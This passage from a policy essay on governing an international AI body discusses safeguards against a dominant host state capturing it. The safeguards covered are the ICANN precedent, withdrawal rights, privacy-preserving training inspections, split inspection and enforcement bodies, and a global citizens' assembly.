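*When public principals give up control over private agents* (Becker 2019) argues that the United States gave up control of ICANN because powerful states and private groups were challenging that control, and because ICANN's reforms had made it unlikely to depart far from its earlier policies. The United States could therefore satisfy its critics without giving rival governments more power.

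The United States also had little to lose. NTIA, which described its role as "largely clerical", checked that ICANN had followed the rules before a contractor changed the central list of top-level domains, such as .com and .uk. A government that controlled the world's most powerful AI would have far more to lose and more reason to fear its successor. If it had gained a decisive strategic advantage, other countries could put little pressure on it.

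ICANN's independence seems to have been useful. According to the Internet Governance Project (2025), which Mueller runs, this independence has protected the internet's registries from struggles between governments. But ICANN is still a California non-profit subject to American competition law, so a state can give up formal control of an institution and keep the influence that comes from hosting it.

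The most useful lesson for an AI body is that the United States agreed to leave after it knew what would replace it. Members of an AI body could settle the permanent terms before the temporary ones begin, while the leading state still needs their cooperation. But they would know less at that point about what AI could do, so the terms might fit badly.

### The right to leave

A right to withdraw gives the majority state a reason to treat other members well, because they can leave and take their money, experts and chips with them. It would do little for the eight members here, because their chips are in American data centres and the body could dominate them even after they left if it already had a decisive strategic advantage. The right would be much more useful to the United States, which could leave the body and keep the data centres.

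Easy withdrawal also weakens the rules. A government that wants to train a banned model can give notice and then train it lawfully. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty lets a state leave with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. But if governments can't leave at all, some will refuse to join, and others may cheat once the rules become too burdensome.

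Governments that leave treaties lose some cooperation from other states. Schmidt studied all the treaties registered with the United Nations and found that after a state left one, the remaining members ratified 7.9 percent fewer agreements with it over the next seven years. That loss might discourage a state from leaving a fisheries agreement, but it would hardly matter to a government that expected to dominate the world.

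Long notice periods may help more. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (Peacock, 2020) describes earlier theoretical work suggesting that they can reduce the temptation to free-ride. The notice period has to be longer than the other states need to respond. If a state could train a dangerous model in six months, three months' notice would be nearly useless, even if inspectors stayed until the last day.

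Requiring notice before withdrawal protects the members that remain, including a state that has captured the institution. A two-year notice period would give honest members time to respond to a state that planned to leave and break the limits. If the United States had captured the body, the same period would give it time to punish a member for trying to leave.

Members could reduce this problem by separating the safety rules from the joint project. A country could immediately stop paying for the project and take back any of its chips on its own territory, but it would remain under inspection for two years. If an independent court found that the body had broken the treaty, members could leave immediately. That power would make the court a target for capture too, and the exception would not help members if the court took a year to decide.

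### Inspections that reveal little else

Inspectors who can see everything could give the United States its partners' trade secrets and the locations of their chips. Bostrom suggests "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must agree before anyone can use a monitoring system, and each official sees only the information they need.

In an AI inspection, the developer could regularly save the state of the model during training and give the inspectors a fingerprint of each saved copy, which is a short number that changes if anyone alters the copy. Inspectors would later choose stretches of the training at random, and computers in a sealed room would repeat them. The inspectors would learn only whether the results match. If the developer lied about 1 percent of the stretches and the inspectors checked 300, the developer would escape detection about 5 percent of the time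 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

If inspectors repeated training and saw only whether the results matched, Japan could prove to the United States that it was keeping to the limits without revealing how its models worked. These checks would also help to restrain the United States, as host, if they covered American data centres. But repeating training takes computing power, and inspectors who see only whether results match could miss a danger they had not thought to look for.

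The method could fail because chips don't always produce exactly the same result twice. Inspectors would have to allow small differences, which a developer might exploit. The United States might also hide a weakness in the inspection equipment or train a model in an undeclared data centre. Members could build the equipment together and look for secret sites using evidence such as satellite images and electricity records, but those searches would reveal more than the sealed room does.

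### Separate bodies for inspection and enforcement

One body could report the facts while another decided on penalties. The United States would then have to influence both bodies to punish Germany for a breach that had not happened. Nuclear inspections already work somewhat like this, since the IAEA investigates and the UN Security Council can impose sanctions.

This division is slow. An Iranian opposition group revealed two secret nuclear sites in August 2002. The agency's board formally found Iran in breach of its obligations in September 2005, and the Security Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006. A four-year delay would be far too long for AI, where Chinese models are only months behind American ones. The treaty could let inspectors order a short pause while the second body considered the case, but whoever had captured the inspectorate could use repeated pauses to hold back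 a rival.

Separating the two bodies would achieve nothing if the United States had 52 percent of the votes in both. The inspectorate could instead give each member one vote and have its headquarters and laboratories outside the United States. Even then, the United States could ignore the inspectors' findings and act alone, as it did over Iraq in 2003.

### Landemore's citizens' assembly

Every safeguard so far relies on governments to restrain one another, but they might instead agree to share power at their citizens' expense. In August 2026 the political theorist Hélène Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposed a process that would end in a global citizens' assembly on AI. A citizens' assembly brings together ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, to hear evidence, debate it and make recommendations.

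The process has three stages, because Landemore fears there may not be time for the best one:

1. AI companies use their chatbots to ask people around the world what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. The chatbots' models turn the answers into a draft constitution for AI within months.
2. People from different countries discuss the draft online with one another, with AI systems as moderators.
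3. Countries hold their own assemblies and, where possible, referendums. A global assembly, which the United Nations could convene, then approves, changes or replaces the earlier drafts.

Parts of this have been tried before. The Conference on the Future of Europe, cited in an earlier proposal in Fortune (2023), included four panels of 200 randomly chosen citizens. Landemore reports that Meta held online discussions among nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries in 2022. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question almost 81,000 of its users in one week, but answering an interviewer's questions doesn't expose people to one another's arguments. Landemore also notes that Anthropic wrote its latest constitution for its Claude models without asking the public.

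An assembly would make it harder for the United States to say it was acting on humanity's behalf. Anyone trying to capture it would also find it hard to bribe the members in advance if nobody knew who they would be. The first stage might take months, and the last would take years.

The host could still influence the result. American companies would run much of the first stage, so the US government could pressure them. Their models would also summarise the answers. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* which found that some models were more secular or individualist than any society surveyed. She hopes later discussions between people would correct such biases. If the global assembly met in New York, the United States could refuse visas to some of its members.

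The finished constitution would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments often violate but which has gained influence over decades. She suggests that countries that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or chip supplies. The United States would have little to fear from this, because it would be the main supplier of both.

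The assembly would have more effect if the treaty gave it one binding power. Members could agree, for example, that the body would expire unless a newly chosen assembly voted to renew it. The United States could still pressure the assembly, or keep the data centres running after the assembly refused, but its partners would then have clear grounds to stop supplying it with money, staff and chipmaking equipment.
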